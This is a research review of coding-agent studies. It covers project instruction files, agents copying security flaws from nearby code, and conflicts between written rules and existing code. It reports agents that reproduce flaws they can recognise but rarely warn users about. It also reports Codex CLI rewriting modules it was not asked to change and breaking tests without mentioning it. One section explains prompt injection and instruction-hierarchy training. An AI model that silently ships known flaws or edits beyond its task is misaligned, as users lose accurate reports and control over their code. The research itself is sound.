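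Real instruction files combine the same kinds of content. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median length was 818 words. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and 17.6% were references, such as commands and pointers to other files. About three quarters of the projects with files had a rule on code conventions, and nearly as many had one on building the software. These subject counts are rough because a language model assigned the subjects, and the human reviewer agreed with it on at most half of the sampled statements.

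Instruction files vary widely in length. *Agent READMEs* (2025) gives the example of a bioinformatics library whose AGENTS.md has 21 lines on commands, code style and folders, while a tenth of the projects in Zarzycki's census had more than 3,010 words of instructions. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, cite a survey of about 2,300 files in which only 14.5% covered security.

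Several harnesses have an `/init` command that makes the agent study the project and write its instruction file. In Zarzycki's census, 15.8% of the projects with instruction files had text typical of such a command.

### Task success with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Each agent attempted each task once with no file, once with a file it had generated, and once with the developers' file. The figures are the percentages of tasks for which the agent's solution passed hidden tests.

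| Model and harness | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex CLI | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini, Codex CLI | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 30B Coder, Qwen Code | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

The developers' files raised the average by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), although a true gain of five points would also fit the data. The model-written files lowered it by 1.8 points, which could also be chance. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of file is stronger (p = 0.038). On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, whose projects have no developer-written files, model-written files lowered the average by half a point.

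Model-written files raised the cost of running the models by 20% on the SWE-bench tasks and 23% on the others, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. The files also changed how the agents worked. The agents used `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, but most of that extra work didn't turn a failure into a success.

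Overviews in instruction files did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before an agent first opened a file that the real fix had changed, and instruction files did not meaningfully reduce that number for any agent. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, even though the text was already in its context. The overviews probably helped little because they repeated documentation the agents could already read, such as the README. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and tended to outperform the developers' files. The researchers recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to instructions the project doesn't already contain.

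*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) tested newer models on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code passed 25 of 45 attempts with the whole AGENTS.md file in its prompt and 24 of 45 without it. Codex passed 29 of 51 with it and 30 of 51 without it. Letting the agents look things up in a set of topic pages didn't help either. The experiment was small, so this is only weak evidence of no effect. Khatri calculates that it would have detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

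The near misses are more informative. In one, the program had to renew its login token before the token expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. That conclusion may be too hasty. The requests were the original developers' descriptions of their changes, and Khatri says that what was missing in another near miss was an "exact behavioral specification", which is at least partly a gap in the request. Still, a general file on style and architecture would not have supplied that specification.

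### Shorter runs

One line in the files Khatri tested did change how an agent worked. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler project, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This result covers only five tasks, and Khatri calls it exploratory. Codex was no faster with the file.

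Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found a similar saving on a larger scale. They had Codex redo 124 small changes that ten projects had already accepted, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. Each change touched at most five files and 100 lines. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, a fall of 28.6%, and the median number of tokens the model wrote fell by 16.6%. The median number of tokens it read rose slightly. The researchers checked 50 results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but did not test whether the code was correct, so it is unclear whether the faster runs were as successful.

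### Files refined on test bugs

Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, raised the number of tasks agents solved by tuning the instruction file. They began with a file that combined a summary of the project's structure with generic advice, such as reproducing a failure before editing. A model then invented ten bugs for the project, attempted a fix for each, judged its attempts and edited the file to address their shortcomings. It repeated this three to five times and kept the file under 3,000 characters. For Django, a web framework, the model replaced a generic line about reading the relevant code with an instruction to trace inheritance through `subclasses.py`.

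Qwen3.5-35B then attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified four times under each condition. It solved 25.5% with no file, 28.3% with the starting file and 33.0% with the refined one. The whole gain came from producing more patches that the benchmark could test at all:

| | Testable patches (% of tasks) | Success among those (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 41.7 | 61.0 | 25.5 |
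| Refined file | 56.2 | 58.6 | 33.0 |

The third column is the product of the first two, up to rounding. The agent produced a usable patch more often with the refined file, but those patches were no more likely to be right. In many of the tasks that the agent solved reliably only with the refined file, the bug report named a public function, but the fix belonged in a different internal file. Shepard and Albrecht suspect that the refined file led the agent to the right place, but they didn't test a version without the lines about specific files. Nearly half of the added lines described a way of working, so a better routine could also explain the gain.

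The experimental setup was unusual. The researchers limited the context to 16,000 tokens, fewer than the 19,700 in Anthropic's simulated bug fix. They also wrote each instruction file from a single version of the project and used it for every task, regardless of which version the task started from. If the file's version was newer than the task's starting version, the file may have described code in which the bug was already fixed.

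The gain also depended on the model and on how long it could work. With a limit of 50 steps instead of 200, the agent solved fewer tasks with the refined file than with the starting file, 23.4% against 29.8%, apparently because it ran out of steps while following the longer routine. A Nemotron model of similar size did best with no file, solving 28.4% of tasks. With the file refined for Qwen, it solved 13.2%, because it often wrote out an analysis of what it would do and ran no command. Many teams give every agent the same text. Of the 2,388 projects in Zarzycki's census that had both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, 1,540 used the CLAUDE.md only to point to the AGENTS.md.

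### Why the results differ

Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens, while the other three experiments measured solved tasks. A file can save time without changing the outcome, but this can explain only part of the disagreement. In the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents took more steps with a file, and GPT-5.2 wrote about 20% more reasoning (text a model produces for itself before acting) with the developers' files. Both studies ran Codex with a GPT-5.2 model, so the tasks and files are more likely than the agent to explain the difference. Lulla and colleagues chose small changes and kept only projects whose files covered conventions, architecture and the purpose of the project.

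Another explanation, from Khatri, is that a file can only show an effect on tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, and these tasks differ from agent to agent. That is a good reason to choose tasks separately for each agent. But in applying it to the earlier disagreement, Khatri describes Gloaguen's agents as Claude models, and three of the four were not.

The quality of the files matters too. An agent that writes a file in one pass tends to summarise what it has just read. The refined files instead recorded responses to particular failures, which is close to what Osmani recommends. In Gloaguen's test, the weakest model gained the most from the developers' files, 7.9 points, and the strongest lost 2.9 points. That would fit Shihipar's account of newer models needing fewer rules, but each agent attempted each task only once, and Nemotron, a small model, did worse with a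 file.

Memory may explain part of the rest, since describing a popular project's layout adds nothing if the model remembers it from training. The refined files helped less often than expected in Django and more often in scikit-learn and xarray, whose layouts are less regular, though this pattern rests on 31 tasks. But developer-written files brought no clear gain in little-known projects either. Success there also didn't differ consistently between changes from before and after the models' training data ended, though that comparison tests whether a model had seen the particular change, not whether it knew the project.

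### Conventions that hidden tests don't check

An instruction file can also help in ways that none of these experiments measure. If a file tells agents to put every tax rate in `billing/tax_rates.py` and they do, the next programmer benefits, but the pass rate stays the same. Two benchmarks from October 2026 try to measure this directly. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) counts a written rule only if it is mandatory, governs the agent's own work and leaves evidence that a checker can inspect. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) uses 121 tasks to test whether written norms help agents with things like changelogs, type annotations and public interfaces.

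Voria and colleagues studied agents' work in real projects. They turned written instructions into small checking scripts and ran them on the agents' commits (saved sets of changes). On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. But they followed 54.4% of the 2,053 instructions every time and never followed 37.3% of them. So agents don't follow every convention as readily as they used named tools in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues.

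These rates are approximate. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and a researcher who checked a sample of the scripts found that 71.3% tested what the instruction asked for. Instructions like "run the linter" leave no trace in a commit, so the study could not count them. It also did not compare projects with and without the instruction, so an agent may have followed a convention only because the surrounding code did.

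The evidence that instruction files improve maintainability is suggestive at best. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed open-source projects before and after they began using agents. Where agents were the first AI tool, cognitive complexity rose by 52.7% in projects with no instruction files or other AI settings in the repository, and by 26.7% in projects that had them. Static-analysis warnings rose by 24.1% and 14.0%, respectively. But teams chose whether to add these files, so some of the difference may be due to more careful teams being more likely to add them. Only 3.8% of the projects with such files had added any before the month they began using agents. The difference in complexity could also be due to chance. If the two estimates were independent, which is only roughly true because they share a comparison group, a gap this large would arise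 about 18% of the time even if there were no real difference.

Copying someone else's rules can make code worse. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that publicly shared rules left the pass rate at about 50% but made programs roughly 40% longer. Rules that the researchers refined using task results kept the same pass rate and shortened the code, from an average of 8.5 lines to 5.7 on 100 SWE-bench tasks. Shorter code leaves less to read, though it is not always easier to maintain.

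Practitioners complain about length as well. In *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, posted on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog in August 2026, the writer describes using Codex, mostly with a simple AGENTS.md, and reports that it commonly wrote two to three times more code than necessary, repeated similar helper functions across files and left unexplained numbers in the code. In one session, producing a few hundred lines took half an hour and shortening them took another four hours. The writer says better guidance files were helping, but objects that good code "should not require extreme measures". The writer used both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and did not compare the results with those from the old file, so some of the improvement may have come from the newer model.

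## Whether agents copy flaws from the surrounding code

An agent can pick up both conventions and mistakes from the instruction file or the surrounding code. Suppose a project contains `order_total`, which has an injection vulnerability because it pastes the customer's name directly into its query, and a user asks for a matching `refund_total`. The agent will probably open `order_total` first to learn how the project stores orders. If it builds the new query the same way, `refund_total` will have the same vulnerability.

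Lopopolo's account of Codex reproducing poor patterns suggests that agents copy flaws from the surrounding code, but one team's experience can't show what the agent would have written in a cleaner repository. Since 2021, researchers have run experiments that vary only the existing code, and most of these measure correctness or security.

### Completion models from 2021 to 2025

The early experiments used models that continued whatever code a programmer had typed. These models had no tools, so they couldn't open other files or correct the code they were continuing. The results don't describe current agents, but most of the explanations people still give come from these experiments.

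OpenAI introduced one of these models, also called Codex, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The researchers wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 short exercises. One should list the planets between two given planets, but it returns nothing when the first planet is farther from the sun than the second. They then asked Codex to solve 158 exercises, each preceded by three solutions to other exercises, either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex solved fewer exercises after the wrong solutions. A comment telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Larger models solved more exercises in both conditions, but according to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the gap between the conditions grew with model size.

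*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) tested whether GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggested code as a programmer typed, would write code with the same flaw as `order_total`. The flaw is called SQL injection, after the language of database queries. The researchers asked Copilot for a function that removes an email address from a list of subscriptions, and changed one detail of the file at a time.

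| Change to the file | Vulnerable suggestions | Valid suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 25 |
| Comment asks for the work "in a secure manner" | 10 | 25 |
| Comment says an SQL injection flaw is fixed | 12 | 25 |
| Safe database function added above | 0 | 18 |
| Vulnerable database function added above | 17 | 18 |

Neither comment helped. The rise from 6 to 10 or 12 could be chance, but the 17 out of 18 could not. Pearce and colleagues concluded that safe or unsafe queries elsewhere in a codebase were the strongest predictor of what Copilot would write. They tested only one task and a few dozen suggestions, but the effect held for both safe and unsafe queries, and later work found the same thing.

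Surrounding code can also cause failures without being copied. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) changed one operator in the opening lines of correct programs and had models write the rest. One program should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The correct opening adds each transaction to the balance. The altered one subtracts it, so a correct ending to the altered version must check whether the balance is above zero. CodeGen-2B wrote an ending that gave the wrong answer for an account with two deposits and no withdrawals. Across all the exercises, it succeeded 3.1% of the time after altered openings, compared with 54.9% after correct ones and 9.3% with no opening.

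Dinh and colleagues read the failures and found that in about 90% of cases the model had written its usual ending, as if the operator were still correct. It had overlooked the error and built on it, but had not repeated it elsewhere. Unlike these models, an agent can fix the faulty line.

A flaw that looks copied from the surrounding code may also come from the model's memory. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, collected 546 bugs from open-source Java projects and gave seven models the code leading up to each faulty line. When the models wrote a buggy line, it matched the historical bug exactly in 15% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, with GPT-4o the highest. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which probably included the old, faulty versions of these projects. They never varied the code before the faulty line, so that code may have contributed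 too. To separate copying from memory, an experiment needs two versions of the same project with an identical task and differences only in the code elsewhere.

### Web services beside good and bad neighbours

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a November 2026 paper from a group at ETH Zurich, contains two experiments of this kind on current agents. In the more tightly controlled one, an agent writes a new web service from a short description and a formal list of the requests the service must answer. The 96 tasks cover 24 services, each written in four programming languages.

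The project folder contains either no other services, up to five finished services with security flaws, or up to five finished services without them. The new service doesn't need any of the others, and the request doesn't mention them. To make the secure and flawed versions, the researchers wrote a small patch for each kind of flaw that fixed it when added and restored it when removed, and they checked that both versions still worked. The score is the correct-and-secure rate.

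Three agents attempted each task three times in each condition. The table shows how many points higher or lower each agent's rate was with neighbours than in an empty folder. The figures for Claude Opus 5 with secure neighbours are calculated from the averages.

| Model | Flawed neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
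| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 4.9 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The loss beside flawed neighbouring code is small and is weak evidence on its own, although all three agents did worse. Together they made 864 attempts in each condition, and chance could easily move a difference between two groups of that size by two or three points. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 7.8-point gap between secure and flawed neighbouring code. More than half of that gap comes from secure examples helping agents, and the rest from flawed ones hurting them.

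### Missing code in real C and C++ projects

The other experiment uses real projects in C and C++, languages in which a program can read or write outside its allotted memory. The researchers started with CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, each with its repair and an input that triggers it. They kept the 253 flaws whose repair changed a single function and whose project contained similar code elsewhere. They reviewed about 50 of these by hand and kept 20, from five projects including the video software FFmpeg and the PDF interpreter Ghostscript.

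For each flaw, they replaced the code containing it with a placeholder and described what the missing code should do, without mentioning the danger. They then prepared two copies of the project, one where similar code elsewhere is safe and one where it has the same kind of flaw. The agent fills in the placeholder, and the attempt succeeds if the project builds and the input known to trigger the flaw doesn't crash it. Five agents each attempted every task five times in each copy, for 100 attempts per agent in each condition.

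All five agents succeeded less often in the flawed copy than in the secure one. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49. It was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded in 91% of its attempts in the secure copy and 42% in the flawed one. The models' memories can't explain this gap, because the task and the project were the same in both copies. Some agents did try to use the original code. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve it in half of its attempts but couldn't, because the researchers had disabled network access. GLM 5.3 mentioned recalling it in 64% of its reasoning.

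The 35.4-point gap in the C and C++ projects can be compared directly with the 7.8-point gap for web services, since both are differences between flawed and good neighbouring code. The paper's abstract instead compares it with the 3.4-point loss, which is the difference between flawed neighbouring code and no similar code. The C and C++ projects couldn't be tested without similar code because the tasks depend on the code around them, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 35.4 points is harm from bad examples and how much is help from good ones.

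The researchers think the gap is larger here because agents have to read the surrounding code to do the task, whereas they can write a web service without reading the code around it. Two features of the experiment probably contribute as well. The researchers selected tasks that had a close match elsewhere in the project, which gives an agent something convenient to copy. Each C or C++ task also tests for a single flaw, so copying or omitting one check can decide the result, while an agent can fail a web service task for many reasons unrelated to the surrounding code.

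### One bounds check

One of the 20 pairs comes from OpenSC, a set of programs for smart cards. The missing code prepares a new file on one type of card. It has to copy the parent folder's path into an array and then add two bytes that identify the file.

Suppose the array has room for 16 bytes. A 10-byte parent path leaves room for the two extra bytes, but a 15-byte path leaves room for only one, and the program writes the other into whatever memory comes after the array. An attacker who controls the path may be able to crash the program or make it misbehave. A bounds check would prevent this by comparing the length of the path with the size of the array before writing anything. The request described the path and the two bytes but not the size of the array.

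OpenSC already contains a function that does the same job for another type of card, MyEID. That function has a bounds check in the secure copy of the project but not in the flawed copy. The researchers published one GPT-5.6 Sol run from each copy. In both runs, the agent searched the project, found the MyEID function, told the user that it matched the request, and pasted its logic into the placeholder. In the secure copy, the pasted code included the check and the attack failed. In the flawed copy, the resulting program crashed.

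The secure run is less reassuring than its result, because the agent's messages about the MyEID code didn't mention the length of the path in either run. The agent also copied a check that is slightly too strict, rejecting a 14-byte parent path that would just fit in the 16 bytes available. In these two runs, the security of the new code depended on which code the agent happened to find.

### What instructions change

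The requests in these comparisons did not mention existing code or security. The researchers repeated the experiments with one of three instructions added, each a sentence or two long. The first told the agent to explore how the repository organises its code and to follow the same structure and style. The second told it to be careful when using existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. The third was a general reminder to follow best practices for security. The table gives the range across the five agents on the C and C++ tasks.

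| Added to the request | Gap between the secure and flawed copies, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 to 49 |
| Follow the same style | 39 to 55 |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 |

Asking agents for consistency made them depend more on the existing code. This is awkward for users because consistency usually makes code easier to maintain, and Neethling's advice to point the agent at a real file to imitate relies on it.

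The warning about existing code and the security reminder both narrowed the gap for every agent, but neither closed it. The reminder worked better for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, and the warning worked better for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 100 attempts in the secure copy but in only 68 in the flawed one. It had succeeded in 42 there without the reminder, so the reminder recovered about half of the 49 points it had lost because of the flawed code. Because it never failed in the secure copy with the reminder, the remaining 32 failures can't come from a general inability to do the tasks.

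The web-service tasks show the effect of a warning more clearly because they include a condition where the agent starts in an empty folder. The instruction to follow the existing style doubled GLM 5.3's loss beside flawed services from 4.5 to 9 points and increased the benefit of secure services. Replacing that instruction with the warning against copying bugs reduced the harm from flawed services for all three agents, but it also reduced the benefit of secure ones. Compared with no instruction, the warning brought Claude Opus 5 back to its empty-folder level, partly helped GLM 5.3 and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

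Agents warned not to bring in bugs weren't told where the bugs were, and they seem to have responded by using existing code less, whatever its quality. If they had inspected the code and rejected only the bad parts, they would have avoided the harm from flawed code and kept the benefit of good code. The security reminder greatly raised the correct-and-secure rate in an empty folder, and secure neighbouring code then added little. Even with the reminder, agents did worse beside flawed code than in an empty folder.

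### Flaws spread when they fit the task

A project full of flaws might make an agent careless in general, or it might give it particular mistakes to copy. To tell these apart, the researchers placed the new web service among others with kinds of flaws that it could not have. For example, a service that never runs system commands can't have a flaw in how it runs them. They told the agents to follow the existing style, which should have made any effect easier to see.

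Flawed neighbouring code of this kind caused only small changes, which differed in direction from agent to agent. In a further test, all the neighbouring code had the same single kind of weakness, and the researchers measured each kind separately in the new service. The weakness in the neighbouring code tended to become more common in the new service. This was especially true of poorly protected passwords, access to files outside the intended folder, and cross-site scripting, which lets one user's text run as a program in another user's browser. The frequency of other weaknesses changed little.

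So a flaw in `order_total` mainly puts functions that also build database queries at risk. A team that can't repair everything can start with the code that agents are likely to imitate in their next task. Adding a good example may be almost as useful, since Copilot in 2021 wrote no vulnerable suggestions below a safe query, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 9 points from secure neighbouring code that it didn't need to read.

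### Flaws that agents can recognise

When asked about their code, the agents usually recognized the flaws they had reproduced. The researchers took the C and C++ attempts in which GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra had reproduced the flaw, and continued each conversation twice, separately. In one continuation, they asked the agent to review its code and say whether it contained any bugs. In the other, they asked why it had written the code that way. They read the answers themselves and counted only those that named the specific flaw or explicitly cited another place in the project with a similar flaw.

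| Model | Named the flaw in review (%) | Cited a similarly flawed place (%) | Had warned the user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7 | 75.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2 | 75.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8 | 78.8 | 0 |

The averages are 69.9% for the reviews and 76.5% for the explanations. The last column is based on the final message of each flawed attempt, written before anyone asked about bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged these messages, so Claude Opus 5.5 helped judge its own. The agents almost never warned users about the problem in these messages. Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9% of its flawed attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

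The review figure probably overstates what agents notice while they work. The question "Does it contain any bugs?" invites the agent to find one, and the researchers asked it only about code that had the flaw, so their test doesn't show how often agents would report a missing check in safe code. Naming a flaw is also easier than repairing it. Still, the question took only one sentence, and the researchers recommend that harnesses add a review after the agent finishes writing.

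Models also write flaws they can recognise when there is no flawed code nearby to copy. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that models can find vulnerabilities in code they have written, and that one model sometimes added a comment such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" and left the code unchanged. The agents that replayed flaws from deployed applications sometimes did the same. Flawed surrounding code makes an existing weakness worse, so removing all of it would not make the agents' code secure.

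### Why agents copy

The oldest explanation is that a language model continues text with more text like it. The 2021 Codex researchers thought their model was better described as trying to continue the prompt than as trying to help the user. They predicted that it would complete confused code with more confused code and insecure code with more insecure code, even if it could do better. *Inverse Scaling* attributes this to training data, where buggy code tends to precede more buggy code, so a model that predicts the text better will also imitate the bugs better. That would explain why the gap grew with model size.

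If this explanation were complete, poor code of any kind should worsen the code that follows. The 2021 experiment fits, since its three wrong examples came from other exercises and their bugs were seldom related to the new one. But in the web-service experiment, flaws that couldn't occur in the new service had little effect. Current agents have also had much more training in following instructions than Codex had. A narrower explanation, that the model reproduces the specific pattern it has just read, is still plausible and seems to closely match the two OpenSC runs.

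Another possibility is that agents put consistency with the project ahead of security. They gave this explanation in about three quarters of cases, and instructing them to follow the existing style made copying worse. But a model explaining its code afterwards can see the resemblance to the similar function in its context, so it could cite consistency even if that wasn't the reason. The explanations deserve some trust because changing the similar function changed the new code. This shows that the function had an influence, but not that the agent was aiming for consistency.

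The harness may encourage this copying. Claude Code's system prompt for newer models includes an instruction to write code that reads like the surrounding code, and the Zurich researchers ran the harness with its default settings. The Claude models may therefore have had a style instruction even in the condition with no added instruction. But this can't be the main cause, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest gap and ran in Codex CLI.

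Dinh and colleagues suggest a more charitable reading, in which agents treat existing code as a hint about what the user wants. Whoever wrote the MyEID function, for example, may have left out the check because they knew that another part of OpenSC guarantees that the parent path is always short. A new employee might reason this way and leave the check out too. This would also explain why agents copied more in the C and C++ projects, where the surrounding code gives much more information about the task than a neighbouring web service does.

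The reviews count against this reading. If an agent had concluded that the check was unnecessary, it should defend leaving it out when asked, but in most cases the agents called the missing check a bug. Dinh and colleagues also say that a good model should use the hint where it helps and at worst ignore it. Agents that treated code as evidence in this way would weigh it against what they know about security, but the warning against copying bugs made them discount good examples along with bad ones.

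The simplest explanation that fits the results is that agents look for the closest existing solution, adapt it and rarely inspect it. The experiments can't show whether they do this out of habit, for consistency or because they trust the project. In each case, the flaw comes from the existing code and the model fails to catch it, so the evidence doesn't rule out either as a cause. The user's request is a less likely cause, since the same request produced safe code in one copy of the project and unsafe code in the other.

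### How far the results reach

The large C and C++ effect comes from 20 tasks in five projects. The researchers needed flaws with a small repair and a close match elsewhere, and they removed exactly the code that a developer had once got wrong. An agent working on an ordinary task will often find no close match, or will write code that has no dangerous step. The 35.4-point effect therefore applies where copying is both easy and harmful, and the average effect across a project must be smaller.

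The contrast between the two versions of each project is also sharper than in most real code. For each task, the researchers kept the original project as one version and rewrote the similar places to make the other, so one of the two was always uniformly safe or uniformly flawed. Real projects often mix safe and unsafe versions of the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't show which one an agent would choose then.

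The measure of success is also narrow. The researchers counted a C or C++ attempt as functional if the project built, without testing whether the new code worked. They checked its security with a single known input, so an attempt that avoided the flaw triggered by that input could contain others. These weak checks probably affect both copies about equally and leave the gap between them intact, but they make the absolute rates look better than they would under stricter tests. The web-service tasks have proper functional tests and show a much smaller effect. Neither experiment varied how hard the surrounding code was to work with, which is a separate problem from insecurity.

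Both experiments stop after a single change. If the project accepts a copied flaw, the next agent will find one more bad example. In the web-service tasks with the instruction to follow the existing style, five flawed neighbouring examples harmed all three agents' code more than one did.

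## Which the agent follows when instructions and existing code disagree

In the experiments on copied flaws, no project rule conflicted with the code the agents copied. The invented AGENTS.md for the `order_total` project includes a rule that agents should pass user input to queries as parameters, but `order_total` pastes the customer's name into its query, so an agent that has read both has to choose which to follow.

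Instructions and existing code can disagree for two reasons. The team may have written the rule recently and not yet updated the old code, in which case the agent should follow the rule. Or the instruction may be out of date because the code has since changed, in which case following it produces code that doesn't match the rest of the project. The agent's context may look the same in both cases.

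### Forty projects with a contradicted file

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with working modules, a passing test suite and a request for a new feature. In every project, the instruction file required one convention and the existing code consistently used another. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, such as whether to use `print` or `logging` for messages and how to store amounts of money. For each kind, the convention required by the instructions in one project was the one used by the code in another, so a model's own preference for `logging`, for example, couldn't favour either source overall. The feature requests didn't mention conventions.

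Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each built every feature four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file and twice without it, for 320 runs in total. Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the file and 30 (4.2%) matched the existing code.

| Without the extra sentence | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
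| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Final replies that named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 |

Claude Code had clearly read the code. In one reply it listed the modules that used `logging` and other conventions "which go against CLAUDE.md", so it treated the code as wrong. A user who reads that reply can at least correct CLAUDE.md.

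Codex CLI almost never mentioned the conflict. In 20 runs it changed the existing modules to match AGENTS.md, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The original tests failed in 17 of those runs when the researchers restored them. In one project, Codex CLI replaced an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) called `Column` with plain text constants, as AGENTS.md required, and the tests could no longer import `Column`. Only these 17 runs in the experiment failed their tests. Following AGENTS.md mostly harmed maintainability, and it harmed correctness only when the agent rewrote code it had not been asked to change.

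Both agents usually followed the instruction file over the existing code for 14 of the 16 kinds of convention. Claude Code followed it less than half the time for each of the other two, amounts of money and configuration. One plausible reason is that new code has to exchange these values with old code. A function that returns 119 euros to a caller expecting 11,900 cents produces a wrong bill, but a `print` next to a `logging` call breaks nothing.

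Agents don't always follow written rules this reliably. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, gave 12 models coding tasks that each came with 25 to 35 rules in places such as system prompts, project files and tool descriptions. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied. Every model did worse, by 3.6 to 7.4 points, on rules that went against what models do unprompted. Xu and Wu's projects were small, and only four or five conventions mattered in each, which probably made the file easier to follow.

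### When the written rule is worse than the code

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the same kind of conflict with a standard of ten rules in a STYLE.md file. Existing modules broke either four of the rules or all ten. In 39 trials, the agents followed the standard in every contested decision.

At first the standard described good practice and the existing code didn't follow it, so the agents might have written the same code without the standard. The researchers then swapped the two. The standard now required agents to divide money as floating-point numbers, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly, and to record times without a time zone, while the existing modules did both properly. The agents followed the standard again, though a model is very unlikely to pick that whole set of bad practices by habit.

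A further experiment compared a correct standard, no standard and a bad one. Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks, and a script recorded how often the agent wrote the better form.

| What the agent had | Decisions scored | Better form |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| No standard, only code that used the better form | 1,065 | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

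In every trial that included a standard, the agent followed it completely. The researchers conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place, and their figures support that for these rules. The script checked only the form of the code and didn't run it, so the experiment measured which practices the agent chose. Some of these practices, such as how money is handled, affect correctness, and others, such as how functions are named, affect maintainability.

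The agents could read modules that did everything the better way, yet they wrote the better form only 33% of the time, so good code does not reliably guide agents without help. In the OpenSC runs, by contrast, the agent copied a neighbouring function almost unchanged. The difference may be that OpenSC already contained a function for the same job, while each task behind the 33% figure needed new logic.

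### Why the written rule wins

Xu and Wu first point to how instructions are worded. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" describes what the code did when someone wrote the line, but it is phrased as a command and still reads as one after the code changes. The harness then gives the model the line as an instruction and the code only as tool output, which developers train models to give lower priority.

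The training protects agents from prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants commands in text that the agent will read. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes one way to train against it. The model receives a rule in a high-priority message, such as never to reveal a certain PIN. A second model writes low-priority messages meant to make the first model break the rule, and a short program rewards answers that follow it. The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average resistance to such attempts across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%.

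The policy behind this training goes through the roles from highest priority to lowest (system, developer, user, tool) and narrows the set of acceptable answers at each step:

```
B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i    if that set is not empty
B_i = B_(i−1)          otherwise
```

B_i is the set of answers still allowed after role i, and C_i is the set that role i's instructions permit. If a lower role's instructions would leave no allowed answer, the model ignores them.

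A model may treat the conventions in existing code as weak instructions from the tool role. If so, when the instruction file requires `print` and the existing code uses `logging`, the model can't satisfy both, so it follows the file. When the file doesn't specify how to print or log messages, the model follows the code. This would explain why existing code influences agents strongly when their instructions don't cover a point and hardly at all when they do.

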